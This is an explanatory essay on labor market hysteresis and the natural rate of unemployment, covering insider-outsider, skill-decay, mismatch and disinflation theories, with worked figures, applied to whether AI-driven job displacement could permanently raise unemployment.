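# Labor market hysteresis and whether AI could permanently raise unemployment

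## What would it mean for AI to raise the floor of unemployment?

Labor market hysteresis is the idea that a temporary loss of jobs can raise unemployment, or lower employment, long after its cause has passed. Economists took the word from physics, where it describes, for example, iron that stays magnetized after the magnet is removed. In the best-known economic use of the idea, *Hysteresis and the European Unemployment Problem*, Blanchard and Summers (1986) tried to explain why British unemployment, never above 3.3 percent between 1945 and 1970, had climbed to about 12 percent and showed no sign of falling. If AI systems take over a large share of office and professional work within a few years, many people could lose their jobs at about the same time, and the question would then be whether unemployment comes back down, and how far.

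This question is hard to state precisely because the official statistics leave out many people without work, and nobody can directly observe the level to which unemployment should return.

### Who counts as unemployed

In the United States the figures come from a monthly survey of about 60,000 households. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How the Government Measures Unemployment*, anyone aged 16 or over who did any paid work at all in the survey week is employed. To be unemployed, a person must have no job, be available for one, and have taken some active step to find one in the past four weeks (people waiting for recall from a layoff need not search). Everyone else is outside the labor force, which consists of the employed and the unemployed together. Three measures follow:

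- The unemployment rate is the unemployed as a share of the labor force.
- The participation rate is the labor force as a share of the adult population.
- The prime-age employment rate is the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job. The age limits keep out most students and retirees.

If 80 of 100 people in that age range work, 5 are looking for work and 15 are doing neither, the unemployment rate is 5 out of 85, or 5.9 percent. If one of the five then gives up looking, the rate drops to 4 out of 84, or 4.8 percent, even though nobody has found a job. Participation falls from 85 to 84 percent, and the employment rate stays at 80 percent.

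This matters for AI because some likely responses to losing a job take people out of the unemployment count. The Bureau does not count attending a training course as active job search, so a laid-off accountant who retrains as a nurse without applying for jobs is not counted as unemployed. A copywriter who loses a full-time job and then edits for a few hours a week is counted as employed.

Since the mid-1990s, typically fewer than one in ten people outside the labor force have said in the survey that they want a job. But the boundary between unemployment and being out of the labor force is blurry for people with poor prospects, who drift in and out of work. Blanchard and Katz (1997), in *What We Know and Do Not Know About the Natural Rate*, thought that which of the two such people call themselves may have little economic significance. In the European slump that Blanchard and Summers studied,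 the participation rate of men fell by 6 percent between 1975 and 1983 while the American rate held steady, so the unemployment figures understated how much worse Europe was doing. Unemployment figures can also overstate weakness in the labor market. Employ America's *It Wasn't a Recession* (2026) describes a recent rise of about one point in US unemployment during which employment and participation went up in most prime-age groups. Any claim that AI has raised the floor therefore needs checking against the prime-age employment rate.

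### The level to which unemployment returns

The "floor" is an everyday name for what economists call the natural rate of unemployment, the rate at which an economy settles when it is neither in a slump nor overheating. Milton Friedman, who coined the term, defined it in *The Role of Monetary Policy* (1968) as the level "consistent with equilibrium in the structure of real wage rates", given the imperfections of actual labor markets, such as the cost of learning about vacancies and of moving to them.

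Friedman argued that unemployment cannot stay below the natural rate. Suppose a central bank wants 3 percent unemployment and the natural rate is higher. It creates money faster, which raises spending. Firms' selling prices rise sooner than the wages they pay, so labor becomes cheaper for them and they hire more. Workers take the jobs because they still judge the wage by the old prices. Once they notice that prices have risen, they ask for higher wages, and unemployment drifts back up. Only ever-faster inflation could hold it at 3 percent. Phelps (1968) developed the same concept in the same year, in *Money-Wage Dynamics and Labor-Market Equilibrium*. According to the summary that accompanied Phelps's Nobel Prize (2006), the gap between actual and expected inflation moves unemployment, and that gap cannot last forever.

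The word "floor" is slightly misleading. The Cleveland Fed's *Unemployment after the Recession* (2010) describes the natural rate as the level "an economy can't go below", but Friedman guessed that an unexpected burst of inflation could hold unemployment below it for two to five years before the effect began to reverse. He also thought the natural rate itself could change. In his view, minimum wages and strong unions raised it, and better information about vacancies would lower it. He conceded that nobody could measure it accurately, which is still more or less true.

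Why should there be a floor above zero at all? Mostly because people leave and lose jobs all the time and finding another one takes a while. Blanchard and Katz put the monthly flow out of employment in the United States at about 3 percent of all workers, with half of them going into unemployment and half out of the labor force. Call the share of employed people who become unemployed in a month the separation rate, *s*, and the share of unemployed people who find work in a month the job-finding rate, *f*. If *u* is the unemployment rate, then each month a fraction *s*(1 − *u*) of the labor force enters unemployment and a fraction *fu* leaves it for a job. Unemployment holds steady when the two are equal, and solving for *u* gives the natural rate:

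*u\** = *s* / (*s* + *f*)

With a separation rate *s* of 1.3 percent and a job-finding rate *f* of 30 percent, the steady-state unemployment rate *u\** is 0.013/0.313, or about 4.2 percent. If *f* falls to 27 percent and *s* stays the same, *u\** rises to 0.013/0.283, or about 4.6 percent. In the US labor force of around 170 million, that is roughly three-quarters of a million more people out of work at any time, with no extra layoffs. These numbers are realistic. *Young Workers Are Finding Fewer Jobs* (Petrosky-Nadeau, 2026) puts the US job-finding rate at about 28 percent before the pandemic, and since 2024 at about 26 percent for prime-age workers and 24 percent for the young.

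Each month, the gap between actual unemployment and *u\** shrinks by a fraction *s* + *f*, which is close to a third. If a wave of layoffs ended and both rates returned to their old values, only about 1 percent of the extra unemployment would remain after a year. Unemployment can therefore stay high for a decade only if something keeps *s* or *f* from returning to its old value.

The formula treats all unemployed people as equally likely to find work, although those who have been unemployed longest find it much more slowly. It also leaves out people outside the labor force. *The Ins and Outs of Long-Term Unemployment* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) includes flows into and out of that group. These flows matter because the number of unemployed people falls when someone stops looking for work, just as it does when someone is hired.

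### Persistent and permanent

*Should We Get Rid of the Natural Rate Hypothesis?* (Blanchard, 2017) divides Friedman's hypothesis into two parts. The first is that inflation cannot lower unemployment in the long run. The second is that monetary policy does not affect the natural rate, and so neither do the slumps it can cause. Under hysteresis, the second part is false, because the natural rate, or floor, moves toward the recent level of unemployment.

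Whether that is possible depends on how one defines the floor. It could mean the unemployment rate that would hold if wages and prices had always adjusted freely, which by definition no slump could affect. Blanchard instead asks what the rate would be if they adjusted freely from now on, given actual history. That definition seems more useful, since assuming away the last recession does not restore the skills workers lost in it.

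The formal definition starts from an equation in which this year's unemployment depends on last year's:

*u*(*t*) = *a* + *ρu*(*t* − 1) + *e*(*t*)

Here *a* is a constant, *e* stands for new shocks, and *ρ* is the share of last year's unemployment that carries over. A one-point shock leaves *ρ* points after one year, *ρ*² after two, and so on. If *ρ* is below one, the shock fades and unemployment returns to an average. If *ρ* equals one, unemployment has no average to return to, because shocks never fade and the current level is the accumulated result of every past shock. Blanchard and Summers reserve the strict sense of hysteresis for this case or, when the equation includes several past years, for coefficients that sum to one. They also use the word loosely for a sum close to one.

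They then estimated *ρ* on about a century of data and got 0.93 for Britain and 0.90 for the United States. What those figures would imply for a one-point rise in unemployment is easy to work out:

| | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Left after 20 years | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, *ρ* = 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 6.6 years |
| Britain, *ρ* = 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 9.6 years |
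| Strict hysteresis, *ρ* = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |

On these estimates, the effect of a shock is persistent but not permanent. The difference matters little to someone who loses a job at fifty-five, but it matters a lot for claims about the future of work. With a half-life of nine or ten years, most of the effect of a shock today would be gone by 2060, while a permanent effect would remain.

The estimates are also less precise than they look in the table. Each has a standard error of 0.04. Lowering the British figure by that much gives a half-life of six years, and raising it by the same amount gives twenty-three. Neither country's figure is far enough below one for the standard statistical test to rule out strict hysteresis.

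Blanchard and Summers found that most of the persistence came from rare jumps in the level around which unemployment fluctuated, not from the smooth decay in the table. British unemployment rose after 1920 and stayed high until the Second World War, and American unemployment did something similar from 1929 to 1939. Both then dropped to a new low level. Something outside the labor market may have caused each jump, or a few bad years may have triggered it, which would be hysteresis. Blanchard and Summers did not believe the data could easily separate the two explanations, and did not try. A *ρ* of 0.93 therefore measures how persistent unemployment is without identifying the cause.

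Three decades later Blanchard argued that "no lasting effect" and "permanent effect" had never been the only two possibilities. Even in standard models, a recession depresses the economy's capacity for some years because firms invest less. Most of the proposed channels of hysteresis also wear off eventually. If long unemployment makes some workers unemployable, the effect ends when they would have retired anyway. A few channels might be permanent, such as research that firms cancel in a slump and never make up. The size and duration of the effects are still unsettled, and depend on the mechanisms that prolong them.

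### A lasting effect or a lasting cause

Unemployment can also stay high or low because whatever moved it is still there, which is a structural shift rather than hysteresis. *A Unified Approach to Measuring u*, by Crump, Eusepi and colleagues, found a long decline in US unemployment that came entirely from fewer people becoming unemployed. Women had become more attached to their jobs, workers and firms had grown older, and fewer jobs were disappearing. None of these changes is the after-effect of a past boom, and if they reversed, unemployment would presumably go back up.

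Technology can raise structural unemployment. Blanchard and Katz explain this using the reservation wage, the lowest pay for which a person will take a job. Unskilled workers earn little more than their reservation wage, so when demand for them falls and lowers their pay, many stop working. Skilled workers earn far more than theirs, and nearly all of them already work, so extra demand for them mostly raises their pay. A technology that shifts demand from unskilled to skilled workers therefore raises overall unemployment, even if total demand for labor stays the same. The effect lasts as long as the technology is in use.

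The usual way to tell the two apart is to look at what happens to unemployment once the cause is gone. That test is hard to apply to AI because nobody expects the technology to go away. The temporary shock, if there is one, has to be the burst of job displacement while firms adopt it.

### Two routes to a higher floor

In *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (2026), US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr takes as his base case a disruption that is painful but relatively short. In his alternative scenario, AI permanently reduces demand for many kinds of jobs, and unemployment could be higher even when the economy is healthy. The floor could also rise in the base case if the people caught in the disruption do not recover from it.

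By the same formula, if AI-driven layoffs pushed the separation rate from 1.3 to 2 percent a month for two years, unemployment would climb toward 6.3 percent. Once the layoffs stopped, it would fall back to about 4.2 percent within a year if the job-finding rate were still 30 percent. But if many of the displaced workers were out of practice by then, or lived where there were no jobs to apply for, and the job-finding rate had slipped to 27 percent, unemployment would settle at 4.6 percent. That lasting increase after a temporary rise in layoffs is hysteresis.

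Now suppose layoffs don't increase, but employers need fewer people each year for the work they want done and post fewer vacancies. The job-finding rate falls to 27 percent and unemployment settles at 4.6 percent. This is a structural shift, and the people looking for work may be as capable as before.

Both routes lead to the same unemployment rate, so the rate alone cannot show which one an economy has taken. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that the US natural rate has risen by about 0.2 percentage points since large language models arrived, mainly because unemployed people have become less likely to find jobs. Even if that estimate is exactly right, it is consistent with either route.

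Other evidence tends to bear on only one route. Proof that displaced workers earn less for decades would show that transitions do damage, but the economy could still be creating as many jobs for humans as ever and filling them with other people. Blanchard and Katz note that unemployment in most countries had no trend over the previous century, despite enormous growth in productivity. That is a good reason to doubt that better technology by itself keeps raising the floor, though AI might differ from earlier technology in this respect. It does not show that transitions are harmless, because in that same century British unemployment stayed high for two decades between the wars.

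The difference between transition damage and a lasting fall in demand for labor should be clearest among people who start work well after the disruption is over. Transition damage falls mostly on workers who lived through it, and it fades as they retire. A lasting fall in demand would also affect each new generation, and it might reduce participation more than it raises unemployment, as people stop looking for work. In Barr's more extreme scenario, unemployment is widespread at first and the labor force shrinks later.

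This test takes decades, but central banks have to act within months. Barr concedes that policymakers may struggle to tell structural from cyclical changes in real time. A central bank that mistakes a temporary rise in unemployment for a structural one will see no reason to fight it, and if hysteresis is real, the delay could help make the rise last.

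## How can a temporary loss of jobs become lasting?

Once a slump ends, layoffs return to their usual rate. If unemployment still does not fall, people without jobs must be finding work more slowly than before. Some theories of why this happens focus on the wages of people who kept their jobs. Others focus on people who lost their jobs, who may lose skills, lose employers' trust, or stop looking for work. Most of these theories date from the 1980s and 1990s, when economists were trying to explain why so many Europeans were still out of work.

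### Insiders and outsiders

Blanchard and Summers thought the most promising explanation was how wages are set. They distinguished insiders, who hold jobs and influence wages, from outsiders, who do neither. Their short companion paper, *Hysteresis in Unemployment* (1986), presents the simplest version of their model.

Each firm in the model has a group of insiders. They set the wage for the coming year before anyone knows how much customers will spend. The firm then decides how many people to employ at that wage, and it has to employ all the insiders before it can hire an outsider. A higher wage means higher prices and fewer jobs, so by choosing the wage the insiders in effect choose how many people the firm can expect to employ. They want good pay and they want to keep their jobs, but they don't care about anyone else's. So they pick the wage at which expected employment equals their own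 number, *n\**. Actual employment *n* differs from that only by the surprise in spending, *e*:

*n*(*t*) = *n\**(*t*) + *e*(*t*)

(Employment is in logarithms here, so *e* is roughly a percentage change.) Everything now depends on who counts as an insider. If the insiders are simply the people who had a job at the firm last year, then *n\**(*t*) = *n*(*t* − 1), and

*n*(*t*) = *n*(*t* − 1) + *e*(*t*)

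When *ρ* equals one, employment follows a random walk, which is hysteresis in the strict sense. Each year starts where the last one ended, and nothing pulls employment back to an earlier level.

Suppose a firm has 100 insiders and an unexpected fall in spending costs ten of them their jobs. Next year there are 90 insiders. They could get the ten rehired by accepting a lower wage, but they would gain nothing, so they set the wage at which the firm will employ 90. Even a full recovery in spending does not help if everyone expects it, because the 90 raise their wage to match and the extra money goes into pay and prices. If a surprise boom instead raises employment from 100 to 105, it stays at 105, since the five newcomers now help set the wage and do not want it to rise so high that they lose their jobs.

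Lindbeck and Snower (2000), in *Insiders versus Outsiders*, explain that the firm puts up with this because replacing workers is expensive, even though the ten people outside would presumably work for less. The firm has to recruit and train newcomers and may owe severance pay to the people it dismisses. Even without a union, insiders can raise the replacement cost further by harassing or refusing to cooperate with anyone who undercuts them. That cost also limits what insiders can get. If an outsider would do the job for $40,000 a year and replacing an insider costs the equivalent of $6,000 a year, the insider can hold out for up to $46,000.

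A firm could avoid the problem by paying newcomers less than existing staff, who would then have no reason to object to extra hiring. Unions have generally resisted this two-tier pay. Blanchard and Summers suggest that existing members fear the cheaper workers will eventually outnumber them and control the wage. They regard the rarity of two-tier pay as strong evidence for their theory.

The assumption that outsiders have no influence at all is too strong, as they acknowledge. When unemployment is high, insiders have more to fear from losing their jobs, and the firm's threat to replace them is more credible. Let *l* be the labor force, and suppose the insiders now aim for employment above their own number by a fraction *b* of expected unemployment:

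expected *n*(*t*) = *n*(*t* − 1) + *b* × (*l* − expected *n*(*t*))

Solving for expected employment and adding the surprise gives

*l* − *n*(*t*) = (*l* − *n*(*t* − 1)) / (1 + *b*) − *e*(*t*)

With *b* = 0.25, four-fifths of the gap carries over from one year to the next. If 10 of 100 jobs disappear, 8 are still missing after one year, 6.4 after two, about 3.3 after five and about one after ten. Blanchard and Summers measured a persistence (*ρ*) of 0.93 for Britain, and *b* would have to be only about 0.075 to produce it.

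Outsiders' influence may also depend on how recently they worked. Blanchard and Summers cite research on Britain by Richard Layard and Stephen Nickell, which found that most or all of the downward pressure on wages came from people unemployed for a year or less. If only the recently unemployed restrain wages, the pressure disappears about a year after the layoffs, and employment again follows something close to a random walk.

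Laid-off workers may also keep their insider status for a while, for instance if the union still represents them. Several bad years in a row then have a lasting effect, but a short slump does not, because people return to work before they lose that status. This would fit the long stable stretches and rare jumps in British and American unemployment. If people lose insider status faster than newcomers acquire it, slumps will have larger lasting effects than booms.

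Lindbeck and Snower, who had developed much of the insider-outsider theory, objected to the strict version. A random walk has no limits, so with enough random shocks unemployment would eventually reach zero or 100 percent. This is a fair objection to the strict version, but it doesn't apply if *b* is above zero. A bigger problem for the theory would arise if laid-off workers could take lower-paid jobs at firms where insiders have no power.

 

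Blanchard and Summers reply that non-union firms may keep pay up to avoid provoking their staff into forming a union, and that unemployment benefits may be worth more than the wages on offer. However, Ball (2009), in *Hysteresis in Unemployment*, studied 20 developed countries and was convinced that hysteresis exists, but found little evidence for the insider channel and more support for theories in which the long-term unemployed lose touch with the labor market.

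### Skill decay and missing vacancies

People who are out of work for a long time may lose some of their skills through disuse. Pissarides (1992), in *Loss of skill during unemployment and the persistence of employment shocks*, explained that firms respond by creating fewer jobs, which can keep total unemployment high even though firms could still hire other applicants.

A firm that advertises a vacancy does not know who will apply. Suppose a worker who is in practice earns the firm $10,000 a year more than the wage, and one who is out of practice earns it $6,000. (Lower pay does not make up the whole difference, because the firm normally gets part of the benefit of a worker's skill.) If one applicant in ten is out of practice, the average hire is worth $9,600 to the firm. If a slump raises that to four in ten, the average falls to $8,400. Recruiting still costs the same, so some vacancies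 are no longer worth advertising. The job-finding rate then falls for everyone, including people who lost their jobs last week and are as capable as ever. As people stay unemployed for longer, more of them get out of practice, so the share of applicants who are out of practice stays high after the original shock has passed.

No single firm has a reason to break this loop. Laureys (2015) points out that job creation changes the mix of skills among the unemployed. Hiring someone helps maintain that person's skills, which partly benefits the next firm to employ them, but firms ignore that benefit when they decide how many people to hire.

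The effect fades as people return to work and recover their skills, and it fades faster if skills return quickly. But Pissarides also showed that the same economy can have more than one equilibrium. In that case, a large enough shock might move it from a state with many vacancies to one with few, and it could stay there.

How fast skills decay is therefore important. Blanchard and Summers knew of little evidence that they decay enough to make people unemployable, and later studies of workers have tested this more directly. In Pissarides's model, however, even slow decay could matter because it lowers the average quality of applicants, even if nobody becomes unemployable.

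### Skills that disappear with the job

Some skills lose their value as soon as a worker is laid off. A steelworker who spent twenty years learning one plant's equipment is just as able after it closes, but other employers may have no use for that knowledge. This loss, called skill obsolescence, does not depend on how long the person stays unemployed.

Ljungqvist and Sargent (1997), in *The European Unemployment Dilemma*, argued that such losses had grown since the 1970s and were especially harmful when combined with generous unemployment benefits. In their model, a worker's skill lies between 1 and 2, and pay is skill multiplied by a wage rate of at most 1. A worker needs nearly eight years of steady work, on average, to climb from the lowest skill to the highest. Benefits replace about 70 percent of previous earnings for as long as a worker is unemployed, but end if the worker turns down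 a job that pays about as much as the benefits.

A laid-off worker who earned the maximum of 2 receives 1.4 in benefits. If the layoff reduced the worker's skill to 1, even the best job on offer pays only 1, and the only reason to take it is to rebuild the lost skill. In the simulations, a worker in this position accepts only a wage rate of at least 0.93 and searches at 6 percent of full effort. With the same benefits but no loss of skill, the worker would find another good job fairly soon.

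Ljungqvist and Sargent compared an economy with these benefits to one without any, at increasing levels of what they call turbulence, the risk of losing skills at layoff:

| Risk of skill loss at layoff | Unemployment, no benefits | Unemployment, generous benefits | Share of unemployed out of work a year or more, generous benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.28% | 6.95% | 1.3% |
| Low | 5.81% | 7.13% | 5.8% |
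| Medium | 5.77% | 8.84% | 23.5% |
| High | 5.73% | 14.87% | 55.6% |

At a slightly higher risk, the economy with benefits had no stable state, because the cost of benefits and the taxes to pay for them kept growing.

The risk of skill loss stays high in the lower rows of the table, so the rise in unemployment there has a lasting cause and is not hysteresis. To study a temporary shock, Ljungqvist and Sargent ran a separate simulation in which 18 percent of workers lose their jobs and all their accumulated skills within two weeks, and conditions then return to normal. Unemployment jumps by about 16 percentage points in both economies. It soon comes back down in the economy without benefits but stays high for years in the one with them. At the worst point, about half of the unemployed in the economy with benefits have been out of work for at least a year, compared with 4 percent in the other.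 Unemployment eventually returns to its starting level in both.

The theory can explain why European unemployment was low in the 1960s even though benefits were already generous. In the model, benefits do little harm as long as people who lose a job can find a similar one. Ball also found that hysteresis was stronger in countries where benefits could continue indefinitely. But a theory in which benefits matter only in turbulent times is hard to test, because turbulence is hard to measure. The simulations also use a fixed layoff rate. If losing or leaving a job puts skills at risk, people will probably try harder to stay in their jobs, which would lower the separation rate and offset part of the effect. And because workers in the model do not mind risk, it cannot show whether the insurance from benefits is worth the extra unemployment.

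*Two Questions about European Unemployment* (Ljungqvist and Sargent, 2008) adds firms' layoff costs to the earlier model. These costs help explain why Europe once had lower unemployment than the United States, since fewer Europeans lost their jobs. After 1980, Europeans who did lose their jobs stayed unemployed for much longer.

### Screening by length of unemployment

Employers may avoid the long-term unemployed even if their skills are intact. An employer who cannot judge applicants well may infer that other employers have already rejected someone who has been out of work for two years. In the theory in *On the effects of ranking by unemployment duration*, this inference is correct on average because firms test applicants and hire the better ones, so those still looking after many months are, as a group, less productive.

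Screening does not necessarily raise unemployment. Blanchard and Diamond, in *Ranking, Unemployment Duration and Wages*, compared firms that choose at random among acceptable applicants with firms that always choose whoever has been unemployed for the shortest time. If three acceptable people apply, one of them gets the job in either case, so the number of vacancies filled and total unemployment are the same. Ranking only changes who stays unemployed, and some people stay unemployed for a very long time.

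Total unemployment can rise if ranking affects wages. When workers bargain, they consider what would happen if they lost their job, and under ranking a newly laid-off worker goes to the front of the hiring queue. Blanchard and Diamond found that this makes wages much more sensitive to how tight the labor market is. In a recovery, employed workers might therefore start to win raises while many long-term unemployed people are still out of work, and those raises would discourage further hiring.

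A mass layoff should make employers less likely to screen out the long-term unemployed. Blanchard and Summers note that a rational employer will think better of the long-term unemployed when many people are in that position for reasons beyond their control. If half the town has been out of work for two years, an employer can infer less about an applicant from a two-year gap.

But employers' beliefs about the unemployed can also be self-fulfilling. In Acemoglu's *An endogenous skill loss model of long-term unemployment* (1992), unemployed people can maintain their skills at some cost, but employers cannot see whether they have. If employers assume that the long-term unemployed have let their skills decline, maintaining them is not worthwhile, and people stop doing it. It may be worthwhile if employers assume the opposite. Neither belief fades on its own, because what employers then observe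 confirms it. Researchers have sent out fictitious job applications to test whether real employers discriminate in this way.

### Mismatch

Unemployment can also stay high because the jobs and the job seekers are in different occupations, industries or places. Jackman and Roper (1987), in *Structural Unemployment*, proposed a way to measure this. They asked how the unemployed would have to be distributed for firms to hire as many people as possible, given where the vacancies are. The answer is that each sector's share of job seekers should equal its share of vacancies. The amount of structural unemployment is then

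*SU* = (*U* / 2) × Σ |*uᵢ* − *vᵢ*|

where *U* is the unemployment rate, *uᵢ* is sector *i*'s share of all job seekers and *vᵢ* is its share of all vacancies. The sum runs over all sectors. Dividing by two avoids counting each misplaced person twice, once as a surplus in one sector and once as a shortage in another.

Suppose unemployment is 4 percent. Factory workers make up 60 percent of job seekers and factories have 30 percent of the vacancies, while hospital workers make up 40 percent of job seekers and hospitals have 70 percent of the vacancies. The shares differ by 0.3 in each sector, for a total of 0.6, and half of that times 4 percent is 1.2 percentage points. To match the mix of vacancies, 30 of every 100 job seekers would have to switch from factory work to hospital work.

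Unemployment would fall by less than 1.2 points if they did, because most of them would still have to search for a job in the new sector. *Do Aggregate Measures of Mismatch Measure Mismatch?* (Entorf, 1996) describes Jackman and Roper's other index, which can be used to estimate the gain. If hiring in each sector is proportional to the square root of job seekers times vacancies, the share of hires lost to mismatch is 1 − Σ√(*uᵢvᵢ*), which is just under 5 percent in the example. Getting those hires back would lower unemployment by a few tenths of a point.

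Mismatch between workers and jobs lasts as long as people are slow to move or retrain. Even if a sector shrinks for good, the unemployment it leaves behind should decline as its former workers find other work or retire and young people choose other careers. This can take a long time. Entorf reports that 17 percent of German men in a survey had moved home for their work between 1955 and 1970, but only 10 percent between 1971 and 1985. People may have moved less because more of them owned their homes. The share of German workers who had never changed occupation also rose, from 63 percent in 1979 to 73 percent in the mid-1980s.

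Jackman and Roper doubted that mismatch explained much of the rise in unemployment. In Britain, mismatch had grown between industries but not between regions. Entorf showed that their index can be misleading when unemployment rises everywhere. If the example starts with 60 factory workers and 40 hospital workers looking for jobs, and 50 more people in each group become unemployed, the shares change from 60/40 to 55/45. The mismatched share of the unemployed falls from 30 to 25 percent, although no one has become better suited to the vacancies. A flat or falling index in the 1980s is therefore weaker evidence against the theory than it looks.

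### Leaving the labor force

Some people who lose their jobs stop looking for another because their chances seem poor or because they qualify for a pension or disability benefit. In the Netherlands, a person classed as totally disabled could receive 70 percent of their last wage (80 percent before 1984) until the age of 65. By the end of 1990, according to Ljungqvist and Sargent, the number of people on Dutch disability benefits equaled 14 percent of the labor force. The unemployment rate doesn't count people who have stopped looking for work, so the lowest rate it falls to can look normal while employment stays low.

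Blanchard and Summers call early retirement a semi-irreversible decision and find it puzzling that a temporary slump would lead anyone to make it. The reason may be that older workers have little time left to benefit from a new job. A 62-year-old who expects to search for two years and plans to retire at 65 would be searching for only one year's pay. Employers who have to train new staff have much the same reason to prefer someone younger.

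A temporary shock can also draw people into the labor force permanently. Blanchard and Summers cite work by Kim Clark and Summers on American women after the Second World War. In 1950, women who had been old enough to work during the war were more likely to be in the labor force than expected from prewar trends, despite the baby boom. Participation was lower than expected among women who had been too young for wartime jobs.

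### How long the effects last

These mechanisms can reinforce one another, so their combined effect can be larger than the sum of their separate effects. Lindbeck and Snower describe how hiring and training costs keep employment low for some time after a shock. Meanwhile, some of the people who lost their jobs become long-term unemployed and compete less effectively for work. Wages therefore stay higher than they otherwise would, which keeps employment low for even longer.

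In a few of the theories, the damage could outlast the careers of everyone who lost a job in the slump. If insiders keep wages too high, or firms have settled into posting few vacancies, people who enter the labor market later will also struggle to find work. Hardship among new entrants therefore does not prove that the economy needs less human labor, though it is evidence against explanations based only on damage to the workers who lost their jobs.

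Other effects of a slump, such as lower investment, should wear off sooner. Some economists blamed Europe's unemployment on the resulting shortage of machines and factories. Blanchard and Summers were skeptical, because firms had invested very little in the 1930s and employment still recovered rapidly once countries began to rearm.

As Blanchard pointed out, harm to particular people ends when they would have retired. That can be decades away. If a slump made a group of workers unemployable, with ages spread evenly from 25 to 64, and all of them would have retired at 65, a quarter of the effect would be gone after ten years, half after twenty, and all of it after forty.

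## Did past recessions raise unemployment for good?

Until the end of the 1960s, unemployment in Western Europe was so low that people talked about a European miracle. It rose after the oil shock of 1973 and kept rising through the 1980s, when oil was getting cheaper again. By 1994, according to Ball (1997), in *Disinflation and the NAIRU*, it averaged 11.5 percent in the European Community. (NAIRU is another name for the natural rate, the level of unemployment at which inflation stays stable.)

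*Explaining European Unemployment* (Blanchard, 2004) attributes the rise in European unemployment to people staying unemployed for longer, not to more people becoming unemployed. In the formula for the natural rate, the job-finding rate *f* had fallen, while the separation rate *s* had not risen much. Hysteresis would produce this pattern, but so would anything else that made firms reluctant to hire.

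### Shocks, institutions and tight money

Economists first blamed the shocks of the 1970s, when oil and other raw materials became much more expensive and the rapid productivity growth of the postwar decades ended. If workers kept expecting the raises they were used to, labor would have become too expensive for firms. But oil prices came back down, and Blanchard finds it hard to believe that workers still had not adjusted their expectations 25 years later. Unemployment also varied between countries even though the shocks were much the same everywhere. Spain ended up with mass unemployment, for example, while Portugal did not.

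By the mid-1980s many economists instead blamed high unemployment on labor market institutions, such as long-lasting unemployment benefits and rules against firing. But most of these already existed in the 1960s, when unemployment was low, and governments mostly loosened them from the mid-1980s on. The Netherlands and the Scandinavian countries later combined generous protection with low unemployment.

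High wages don't explain the later years well either. Blanchard calculates that European wages had returned to the path justified by productivity, or fallen below it, while unemployment was still high. This is a problem for any theory in which overpriced labor keeps people out of work, including the insider model.

Ball thought the usual explanations overlooked central banks. In the 1980s most rich countries raised interest rates to lower inflation, a policy called disinflation. Economists generally agreed that this caused recessions. If hysteresis exists, the recessions should also have raised the natural rate of unemployment, and by more where disinflation was larger or took longer.

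To test this, Ball compared 20 countries between 1980 and 1990. The estimates of the natural rate relied on wage growth: if it is slowing down, unemployment is presumably above the natural rate. The natural rate rose in 17 of the 20 countries. Six measures of labor market institutions explained very little of the difference between countries, but this equation explained about three-quarters of it:

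change in natural rate = −1.2 + 0.092 × *D* × *B* + 0.084 × *L*²

*D* is the fall in inflation in percentage points, *B* is the number of years a person can draw unemployment benefits (Ball counted unlimited benefits as four years), and *L* is the length in years of the longest disinflation. The last column of the table shows what the equation implies for six of the countries.

| | Fall in inflation (points) | Length (years) | Benefits last | Actual change in natural rate | Change implied by equation |
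|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 15.0 | 7 | no limit | +9.3 | +8.4 |
| Spain | 8.9 | 8 | 3.5 years | +8.7 | +7.0 |
| Italy | 15.1 | 7 | 6 months | +3.6 | +3.6 |
| Belgium | 3.3 | 4 | no limit | −0.5 | +1.3 |
| Portugal | 3.2 | 3 | 6 months | −1.4 | −0.3 |
| United States | 8.1 | 3 | 6 months | −1.4 | −0.1 |

Ireland and Italy reduced inflation by the same amount over the same number of years, but the natural rate of unemployment rose far more in Ireland, where unemployment benefits never ran out. Belgium's benefits also had no time limit, but its inflation was low to begin with, so it had less to bring down. The size of the benefits, as opposed to their duration, made no clear difference.

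Ball chose this equation after trying several others on the same 20 countries, so it probably fits them better than it would fit new data. Causation could also run the other way. Suppose a country's labor market was deteriorating in the 1970s and its government tried to hold unemployment down by stimulating the economy. Inflation would be high by 1980, and the country would need a large disinflation, while the natural rate might keep rising for reasons unrelated to tight money.

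Blanchard, who discussed the paper at a conference, suggested testing the effects of inflation in 1980 and 1990 separately. A deteriorating labor market might explain high inflation in 1980, but not especially low inflation in 1990. Ball ran the test and found that low inflation in 1990 was associated with a rising natural rate at least as strongly as high inflation in 1980 was. That is fairly good evidence that disinflation itself contributed to the rise.

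*The Role of Shocks and Institutions in the Rise of European Unemployment* (Blanchard and Wolfers, 2000) combined the two older explanations, economic shocks and labor market institutions. In data on 20 countries since 1960, shocks could explain the general rise in unemployment, and their interaction with institutions could explain the differences between countries. The same shock raised unemployment by more, and for longer, where benefits lasted a long time, firing was difficult, or wage bargaining was poorly coordinated. Stephen Nickell later argued, using better data on how institutions had changed, that institutions had also done more to raise unemployment on their own than the paper had suggested. *European Unemployment Revisited* (2016), which reran the model on newer data, found that reforms and capital flows between countries helped explain later rises and falls in unemployment.

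This could be a structural shift rather than hysteresis, since productivity growth stayed low and rigid labor markets may cope badly with slow growth. But Blanchard notes that most European governments responded to the unemployment of the 1970s with more generous benefits and stricter firing rules, which he thinks probably raised the natural rate. If so, a temporary shock had a lasting effect through the policies governments adopted in response.

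Inflation can help separate these explanations. If weak demand is pulling the natural rate up, unemployment stays above that rate as it rises, so inflation falls. If the natural rate rises for some other reason and unemployment lags behind, inflation rises. Ball's later study, *Hysteresis in Unemployment* (2009), found eight cases since 1980 in which a country's natural rate rose by at least three points within ten years, and all eight involved a large fall in inflation.

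But many disinflations did not raise the natural rate, and it hardly changed in the United States and Norway. Ball (1999) found that hysteresis was stronger in countries whose central banks responded weakly to the recession. The US Federal Reserve cut interest rates sharply once a recession had begun, while many European central banks kept theirs high until they had clearly defeated inflation. A long slump seems to do more lasting damage than a short one, even if the short one is deep.

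### Recessions that central banks caused deliberately

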